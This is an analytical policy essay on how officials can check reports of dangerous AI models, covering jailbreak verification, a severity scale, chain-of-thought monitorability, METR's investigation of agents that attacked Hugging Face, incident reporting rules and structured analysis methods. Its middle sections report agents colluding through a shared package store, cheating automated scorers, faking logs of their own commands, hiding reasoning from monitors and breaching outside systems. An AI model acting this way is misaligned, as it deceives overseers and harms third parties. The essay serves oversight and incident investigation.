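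Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for early action. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited multi-agent incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in arguing for binding federal standards. They wrote that the substantial catastrophic risks of advanced AI should now be clear. The incidents are good evidence that models can escape human control and that companies' voluntary safeguards sometimes fail. They are weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because none was close to that scale. The groups also complained that companies have not been fully open about losses of control. This is a better argument for acting early, because outsiders cannot gather proof from logs that only the company holds.

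Anthropic's draft bill intensified the dispute in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Commerce would have to make a detailed case in court, separately from anything an independent evaluator had found, and the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In terms of the break-even rule, the court would have to consider C but not A.

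Calvin's objection is serious, but it may overstate the imbalance. To win, Commerce would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the judge would already have heard a good deal about the harm. The quality of the evidence is a more practical worry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and he expects them to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least demanding audits.

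Anthropic said that the draft contained proposals it had already been advocating, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The company has a better defence in the June order, when Commerce shut down its most important models in an evening on evidence that the company says it never properly saw. An independent judge could have asked for that evidence first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less sympathetic, and thinks Anthropic is more afraid of rules that the government might enforce against it than of a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

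The disagreement is largely about which error the law should guard against. A court hearing protects companies from false alarms and abuse, but it takes time. If the $5 billion of avertable harm in the earlier example built up evenly over three days, a two-day hearing would leave only about $1.7 billion to avert, and the threshold for the $100 million pause would rise from 2 to 6 percent, even if the judge agreed with the government on every point. The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one.

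An order that took effect immediately but went before a judge within about three days would protect companies without leaving a real threat unchecked for so long. None of these proposals requires that. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest. It would let a company petition the appeals court the day after an order, but it sets no deadline for the court to rule.

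## Checking the report that raised the alarm

Before an official can choose between blocking a technique and pausing a model, someone has to check whether the report that raised the alarm is correct. Suppose a security firm tells a ministry that it has jailbroken a frontier model and used it to write code that takes control of a common brand of water pump. The firm is respected, and two other companies have already phoned with concerns. The ministry's staff can learn a lot within hours from six checks.

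### The first six checks

The staff should first get the firm's original report. They need the exact prompts, the model's complete answers, its version and settings, the date, and the number of attempts. Summaries often omit failed attempts, and a reader would judge the claim "the model wrote an attack" differently after learning that 28 of 40 attempts failed. The developer needs the same document. In June, Anthropic had to guess that Amazon's report was the basis for the order.

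Next, they should write down who produced the report, how that person got access to the model, who paid for the work and what anyone stands to gain. If the firm sells a product that blocks such attacks, they should check its result rather than dismiss it, because a prompt that works for the firm should also work for a tester with nothing to gain. Motive matters more when nobody can repeat the observation, as with Curveball's account of mobile weapons laboratories.

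The two phone calls may add no evidence beyond the firm's test. Suppose the staff begin with a 10 percent probability that the threat is real (odds of 1 to 9), and each of the three warnings is three times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. If each company ran its own test, the warnings multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 75 percent. If the two callers had only heard about the firm's test, the staff have one piece of evidence and the probability is 25 percent. The staff can usually find out by asking each caller, "Did you run the prompts yourselves, and if not, who told you?"

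Somebody outside the firm should then try to reproduce the result. The testers should decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what counts as success, or they may stop at the first impressive answer. They also have to run the code on a real pump that is cut off from any network, since a model can write attack code that looks convincing but does nothing. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for routine assessments would suit urgent retests too, if the government arranged this in advance. The centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities and technical staff.

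Running the same test on weaker or already public models measures the capability gain if the comparison is fair. The firm may have spent three weeks adjusting its prompts to one model, so using them unchanged on another could make the first look uniquely dangerous. Prompts that contain most of the answer can instead hide a real difference between models. If the firm told the model which line of the pump's software was faulty, a weak model might also exploit the fault, even though it could never have found it. Testers should put the same effort into adjusting the prompts for each model and also try the task without the hints.

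The remaining check is to ask the developer for its logs, which may show whether anyone else has used the technique, from which accounts and since when. Reading them can take days, so this check will probably finish last. But a request to preserve them should go out in the first few minutes, because companies routinely delete old logs and keeping them a little longer costs almost nothing.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

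| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak demonstration | The safeguards failed on particular prompts | The answers may be harmless or easy to get elsewhere |
| Capability test | What the model can do on set tasks | The model may cheat, or may do less than it can |
| Incident logs | What an agent did, and when | Entries may be missing, faked or selected by the company |
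| Written reasoning | Why an agent acted | The model may leave out what mattered |
| Staff disclosure | What the company knows but has not published | The employee may have seen only part of the story, or may hold a grudge |

A jailbreak on its own is weak evidence of danger because almost every model can be jailbroken. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

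A high score on a capability test may mean only that the model found a way around the task. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Testers should therefore look at how a model got each answer, rather than rely on asking it, before they report a score.

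Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal intentions that the actions don't show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs of planned misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the chance to monitor it might not last.

The warning now looks right. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, so the text may not contain the reasoning that mattered.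 Another is that they are better at leaving things out when a tester tells them to. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, notes that the study gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models reason better without writing out their steps, and that later training can give models more control over what they write.

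An official should give incriminating reasoning much more weight than innocent reasoning. Suppose agents that break a rule on purpose write something incriminating in their reasoning 60 percent of the time, and agents that break it by accident do so 1 percent of the time. If investigators initially think the two explanations equally likely, finding nothing incriminating lowers the probability of a deliberate breach from 50 to about 29 percent. If newer models write something incriminating in only 20 percent of deliberate breaches, finding nothing lowers it only to about 45 percent. An incriminating passage would still be strong evidence, because it would be 20 times as likely in a deliberate breach as in an accidental one.

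Staff disclosures are often the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see what the employee saw. An official can at least ask whether the employee witnessed the event or heard about it, and get the date and title of a document that the government can then request from the company. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, which should increase the number of disclosures but not necessarily their accuracy.

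### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks on the severity scale it was drafting with Amazon and other companies. It argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

The table applies the four criteria to the water pump report, using invented test results.

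| Criterion | What it measures | Invented finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | No public model can write the attack, and it saves an expert two weeks | High |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | It works on one brand of pump and fails on four other kinds of equipment | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little human effort it takes to turn it into an attack | A single prompt works in 12 of 40 attempts | Fairly high |
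| Discoverability | How easily other people could obtain the technique | A specialist needed three weeks to find it, and nobody has published it | Low |

These scores describe a real danger that very few people can exploit yet. The ministry should ask the developer to block the technique, keep the prompt secret and check the logs for anyone else using it. If somebody posts the prompt online, the discoverability score will rise to high within hours, and the case for a pause will be much stronger.

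Anthropic's post did not assign numbers to the criteria or give a rule for combining them, and adding up scores would be a mistake. If each criterion were scored from 0 to 3, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new but was broad, easy and well known would score 9 out of 12. One that scored 3 for capability gain and 1 for everything else would score 6, although it is far more dangerous. Officials should look at capability gain first, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however widely it spreads.

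The criteria also leave out how much damage an attack would do, so taking over a city's water pumps could get the same score as taking over its vending machines. Yet Anthropic's own example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, depends on the amount of damage.

Anthropic called the scale a work in progress, invited other developers to join and said more details would follow soon. It also promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. Some of the companies drafting the scale develop models that it would be used to judge, so officials can use the four criteria but should score them using independent tests.

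### The missile warning of 9 November 1979

When there is no time to reproduce anything, an official can still look for a second source unlikely to fail in the same way as the first.

On 9 November 1979, computer screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. The launch was part of an exercise. According to the Space Force, engineers had scheduled a test of new warning software using a simulated third world war, which was meant to run on an off-line backup system.

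Sources disagree about how the simulation reached the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion and says that test software had inexplicably transferred its data to the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, later wrote that testers could not replicate the exact failure.

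Officers quickly recognized the warning as false because they could check it against other sources. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence to President Jimmy Carter. Within 60 seconds, officials had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working. By Brown's account, an emergency conference concluded that the warning was false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

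Brown was in charge of the department whose system had failed, so his account also needs checking. According to the headline of a separate National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If so, Brown made the recovery sound smoother than it was.

Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The military did not put any nuclear forces on higher alert.

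Nobody could have built these safeguards in six minutes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor while the radars tracked the missile itself, so a fault in one was unlikely to affect the other. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD's computers. Officers followed a procedure with three levels of conference, each involving more senior people. They were well practiced, having held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 alone.

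The direct feeds proved useful again in June 1980, when a faulty chip began randomly replacing zeros with 2s in NORAD's messages. Two command posts saw missiles that did not exist. Both warnings came through NORAD, so one did not confirm the other, and the direct feeds showed no missiles. NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. It succeeded three days later, but the test set off another alert, and bomber crews had to start their engines again. Testers who try to reproduce an AI agent's escape could cause a similar problem if their test environment is connected to the internet.

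An AI ministry would need its own preparations: access to the newest models, older models ready to run, a contact at each developer who can supply logs, and a secure place to test. These can become unavailable just when the ministry needs them. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents in one of them took action against real people, which it reported in August 2026. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. A ministry that needed those tests in September would have had to find someone else to run them.

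The officers in 1979 were also lucky. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tension between the superpowers was low, which made people sceptical from the start. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been jumpier during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles. In 1985, GAO, the congressional audit agency, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the false warnings of this period, and that the repairs would cost over $16 million.

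### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. This was a real threat, and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine it. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

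The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating through a shared store of software packages, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning was useful because it showed they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They planned to fake the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

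METR also tested whether the transcripts OpenAI had provided were complete. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. They estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Officials can check any developer's logs in the same way, by seeing whether they include events known from another source.

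But complete logs can still be false. The agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained such fakes. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attackers had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

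OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the agents had got into its systems. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. It acknowledged that it made some judgement calls in drafting because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

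A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Such access would be better, particularly for a company less cooperative than OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's control did not keep very embarrassing findings out of the report, and METR wrote that it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had marked.

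The investigation started 16 days after the attack ended, too late to inform an emergency decision. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. If companies kept such logs, an outside team could start much sooner.

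### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

Officials can't check an incident they don't know about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

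California's definition of a critical incident covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could therefore learn that criminals had copied its best model and have no duty to report it under that part of the law until someone was hurt. A newly discovered jailbreak that had harmed nobody would normally fall outside the definition too.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, the government could not investigate while the evidence was fresh, assess the damage for itself, check its other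 systems for similar intrusions, or decide whether to warn patients.

A 72-hour rule would probably have helped if it had required OpenAI to notify Australia. The California and New York laws require reports to American authorities, so neither would have guaranteed Australia a warning. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely examines its logs could report a breach months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

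## Testing other explanations of the evidence

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's jailbreak technique worked on Fable 5 but disagreed about whether it gave attackers anything new. Alternative-hypothesis analysis is meant for disputes like this one. Analysts list several explanations and check which ones the evidence counts against. The best-known version is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer published in 1999.

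### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop once they have found some. The same evidence often fits other answers too, so the search proves very little. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps for avoiding this:

1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who have different backgrounds.
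2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation.
4. Remove items that fit every explanation equally well, and reword the explanations if necessary.
5. Read down each column, looking for evidence that refutes the explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
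6. Find the few items on which the result depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

To illustrate the third and fourth steps, Heuer invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein would be worthless as evidence, because he could promise peace and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be useful evidence, because they would be more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

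Heuer also distinguished unproven explanations from disproved ones. He advised analysts to keep considering an unproven explanation until they find positive evidence against it, or at least until they have searched properly and found nothing in its favour. His example was deception, which leaves few traces when done well. A flaw in a model's safeguards that nobody has exploited yet also leaves few traces.

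The table is only an aid. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," Heuer wrote. An analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left something important out of the table and should add it.

### The Fable 5 evidence in a table

Three explanations cover most of what people argued about in June:

- Unique abilities: Amazon's technique lets users reach hacking abilities that only Mythos-class models have.
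- Ordinary abilities: the technique gives users only help that they could get from other public models.
- Wider weakness: the technique itself gives only ordinary help, but it works because of a flaw that other prompts could exploit to reach dangerous abilities. Nobody has shown such prompts yet.

Anthropic uses similar categories. It distinguishes universal jailbreaks, narrow but harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which get answers only to requests that the safeguards block as a precaution. The company classified every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor, which corresponds to the second explanation.

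| Evidence | Reported by | Unique abilities | Ordinary abilities | Wider weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable did security work that its safeguards should have blocked | Both sides | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the White House | Press | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The NSA confirmed Amazon's findings | Unnamed official | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases | Anthropic | Fits | Fits | Fits |
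| Weaker models reproduced the results | Anthropic | Strongly against | Fits | Fits |
| An outside expert judged the requests defensive | Moussouris | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
| Thousands of hours of attacks found no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| CAISI found the old and new safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against |

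The first four rows fit all three explanations, so Heuer's fourth step removes them. Those rows include nearly everything that alarmed officials on 12 June. Even the NSA's check doesn't help distinguish between the explanations if it confirmed only that the prompts worked, because that is equally likely under all three.

If a strong mark counts as two points and a weak one as one, there are four points against unique abilities, two against a wider weakness and none against ordinary abilities, so ordinary abilities comes out ahead. But the sixth step shows how much this result depends on evidence from Anthropic. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was faulty, perhaps because the testers gave those models hints, the score against unique abilities falls to two. If an official sets aside everything that only Anthropic reported, one weak mark remains in the table, and it comes from an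 expert Anthropic chose. Nothing would then distinguish ordinary abilities from a wider weakness.

Officials could have reduced this dependence by asking the government's own testers, including CAISI, what they had found. The comparison with weaker models was harder to replace because Anthropic did not publish the results until 30 June.

### Updating the likelihood with numbers

Analysts can replace the marks in the table with estimates of how probable each item of evidence would be if each explanation were true. The calculation below compares only two explanations, unique abilities and ordinary abilities. All the numbers are invented.

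| Evidence | Probability if the abilities are unique | Probability if they are ordinary | Likelihood of unique abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | 10% |
| Amazon's chief executive warns the White House | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Weaker models reproduce the results | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2% |
| The same result, as a sceptic reads it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% |

The warning gives odds of 1.5 to 9, by the same arithmetic as the overnight transfer in the stolen-weights example. The reproduction by weaker models is nine times as probable if the abilities are ordinary, so the odds fall to 1.5 to 81, a probability of just under 2 percent.

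The sceptic accepts Anthropic's result but suspects that Amazon tried the technique only on easy code. Weaker models could then reproduce the results about half the time even if the abilities were unique. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 16.2, or a likelihood of about 8 percent.

This difference could change the decision. On the illustrative ladder of measures for a $10 billion threat, a three-day pause for everyone becomes the best choice when the probability exceeds 6 percent. The sceptic would therefore order the pause, while the other official would barely have grounds to limit the model to vetted users.

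A test on harder tasks would settle most of the two officials' disagreement. Testers would choose hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and weaker models can't, then try Amazon's technique on Fable with its original safeguards. Suppose the technique would succeed 95 percent of the time if it unlocked unique abilities and 5 percent if it did not. A success would raise the officials' estimates to about 26 and 64 percent, both above the 17 percent that the ladder requires for an 18-day withdrawal. A failure would leave both estimates at half a percent or less, too low to justify anything beyond blocking the technique.

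The secret evidence might already include such a test. If the NSA got Fable to build a complex attack that GPT-5.5 could not, that would be strong evidence of unique abilities, regardless of the results on Amazon's easier examples. Amazon's full report could provide similar evidence if it describes harder tasks than the ones Anthropic has discussed. Proof that a China-linked group had access, as suspected, would make misuse more likely and so increase the expected harm, but it would show little about the jailbreak unless the group had used the technique to do something that other models could not.

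### What experiments have found

Researchers have published only about half a dozen experiments on Heuer's full method, and most found little or no benefit, although Heuer called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduces people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. The researchers gave 24 employees of a research company 60 items of evidence, in four batches, about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Half of the participants used ACH, and all of them divided 100 points among three explanations after each batch. An earlier report by the same team (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment more fully.

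Participants in both groups gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. ACH greatly reduced this bias among people without experience in intelligence analysis. The correlation between their earlier confidence in an explanation and their later ratings of the evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These subgroups had only five to seven people each. The comparison is also less reliable because ACH users rated evidence as it arrived, while the others rated it at the end. The experiment could not measure accuracy because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

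A later experiment gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem that did have a right answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported the analysts' probability estimates, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined how the analysts reached their conclusions. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they don't count as two failures of ACH.

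Trainers taught ACH to half of the analysts, chosen at random, and told them to use it. All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 clues, such as the man's age and the languages he spoke. They also knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so they could have calculated the probability that he belonged to each one. The most likely tribe was the Conda, at 46 percent.

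Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the right tribe (36 percent), compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 percent). Blind guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The ACH users' probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the others' by 21, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On average, each person's four probabilities added up to 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it, both far more than 100 percent.

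People who used ACH were much better at judging which clues were useful, and 60 percent of them checked how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with 4 percent of the others. But judging the clues better did not lead them to better answers.

Heuer's rule for combining evidence, which ranks explanations by how little evidence counts against them, may be partly responsible. Suppose four items are each three times as probable under explanation A as under explanation B, and a fifth is half as probable under A. Together they favour A by about 40 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 2). If an analyst marks the first four as fitting both explanations, only the fifth counts against either one, and it counts against A, so ACH ranks B first.

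The method also has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with. Only 12 percent of the ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't use ACH. In the Fable calculation, this would be like leaving out the 10 percent starting estimate.

Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of relying solely on evidence against each explanation, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. The experiment therefore tested ACH as recently trained analysts use it, and is weaker evidence of how well the method works when Heuer's steps are followed perfectly. For an official planning for emergencies, the way analysts actually use ACH is more relevant, because tired staff are unlikely to follow the steps better than analysts in a classroom.

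The evidence in the tribe problem was also unrealistically tidy. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used messier evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, with vague words like "likely" and informants of varying reliability. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. ACH users were no better than the others at giving probabilities that were consistent with one another and with how they had interpreted the evidence. When a clue fit both explanations equally well, they tended to treat it as support for the one it mentioned. The cases had no known answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy directly.

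Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. They did so even more when the overlap was made more obvious. Someone therefore has to merge repetitive reports into a single row before filling in the table.

Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the British government teaches, using a scenario based on intelligence about Iraq's weapons. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which participants saw the evidence. But the experiment was small and had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it is weak evidence that ACH has no effect on bias.

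Mandel co-wrote most of the papers that tested accuracy or coherence, and he has criticised ACH for years. This is not a reason to reject the results, since readers can inspect the methods, but a large experiment by a separate team would add more than another paper from his team.

AI researchers have also begun to use ACH and similar methods. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, includes ACH in a list of structured techniques. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system in which several AI analysts look for the cause of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Each analyst works in a separate session with a different technique, and must list at least one piece of counter-evidence or state that it found none. The system counts agreement between analysts as corroboration. Such a system could help a government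 compare explanations quickly, but AI analysts that run on the same model may share its mistakes. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked separately.

### The case for keeping ACH

The Federation of American Scientists (2006) cited an early comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, as finding that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues describe Folker's results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

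A better defence of ACH is that it leaves a record. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues partly because the table shows what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. If officials had filled in an ACH table on 12 June, Congress could have asked about particular rows instead of asking Kessler whether a phone call had caused the order. But the record is useful only if it matches the analysts' reasoning. In the experiment with British analysts, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Reviewers should always ask about such a mismatch.

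Defenders also argue that ACH makes people consider explanations they would otherwise ignore. The tribe experiment could not test this properly, because the researchers gave everyone the four possible answers. In real emergencies, officials often fail because the right explanation never occurs to them. American officials in August 1964 might have done better if someone had listed the possibility that the intercepted message was about salvaging damaged boats.

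Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a simple problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a harder one. This argument is persuasive about weighing evidence, which the simple problem tested, but much less so about thinking of explanations, since participants didn't have to think of any. It therefore seems sensible to keep the list of explanations and the search for counter-evidence, and to drop the scoring.

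### Averaging and correcting probabilities

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' answers more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. An official can do this in seconds. If an adviser gives likelihoods of 20, 70 and 50 percent to three explanations of which only one can be true, the total is 140 percent. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 14, 50 and 36 percent.

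Averaging the analysts' estimates also helped, and combining as few as three analysts produced most of the gain. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 reduced the original error by 61 percent. Some of this improvement did not depend on expertise, because averaging also made randomly generated answers less wrong by pulling them away from the extremes. However, averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the answers came from analysts. These results come from a single problem, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

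Averaging advisers' estimates can reduce error because their mistakes partly cancel out. If three advisers are each typically wrong by 12 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by about 7 points (12 divided by the square root of 3). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 10 points. If they all make the same error because they read the same misleading summary, averaging doesn't reduce the typical error of 12 points.

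Advisers should therefore write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's and before any ACH exercise, preferably working from the original report. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, averaged judgements were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and the difference grew with group size.

Training in probability can also help, if it takes place before the emergency. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in forecasting tournaments held over four years. The tournaments were about world politics, so the benefit for judgements about AI models could be larger or smaller.

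### A version that fits on one page

An official with little time can keep the most useful parts of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and leave out the scoring. The official lists, on one page, three explanations with their likelihoods, the fact that would best distinguish them, and the fastest way to establish that fact. No experiment has tested this short form, but it takes minutes to complete and makes it obvious when the decisive fact is missing.

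The example below shows how the page might have looked on the afternoon of 12 June. The likelihoods are invented: a 10 percent chance that weaker models would reproduce the results if the abilities were unique, and a 90 percent chance under either of the other explanations.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Three explanations (the average of three advisers' private estimates) | Unique abilities 10%, ordinary abilities 70%, wider weakness 20% |
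| Most diagnostic fact | Whether weaker public models can produce the same results. Anthropic says they can, but we have no independent test |
| Fastest test | Run Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| If the weaker models succeed | Unique abilities 1%, ordinary abilities 77%, wider weakness 22% |
| If they fail | Unique abilities 50%, ordinary abilities 39%, wider weakness 11% |

The fast test is worth running because its two possible results would lead to very different decisions. But even a reassuring result would make a wider weakness slightly more likely than before, because weaker models would also succeed if that weakness existed. Testing for a wider weakness would require trying many variations of Amazon's technique on clearly dangerous requests. That takes longer, so the official should assign this work at the same time as the fast test.

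## Stating likelihood and confidence

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

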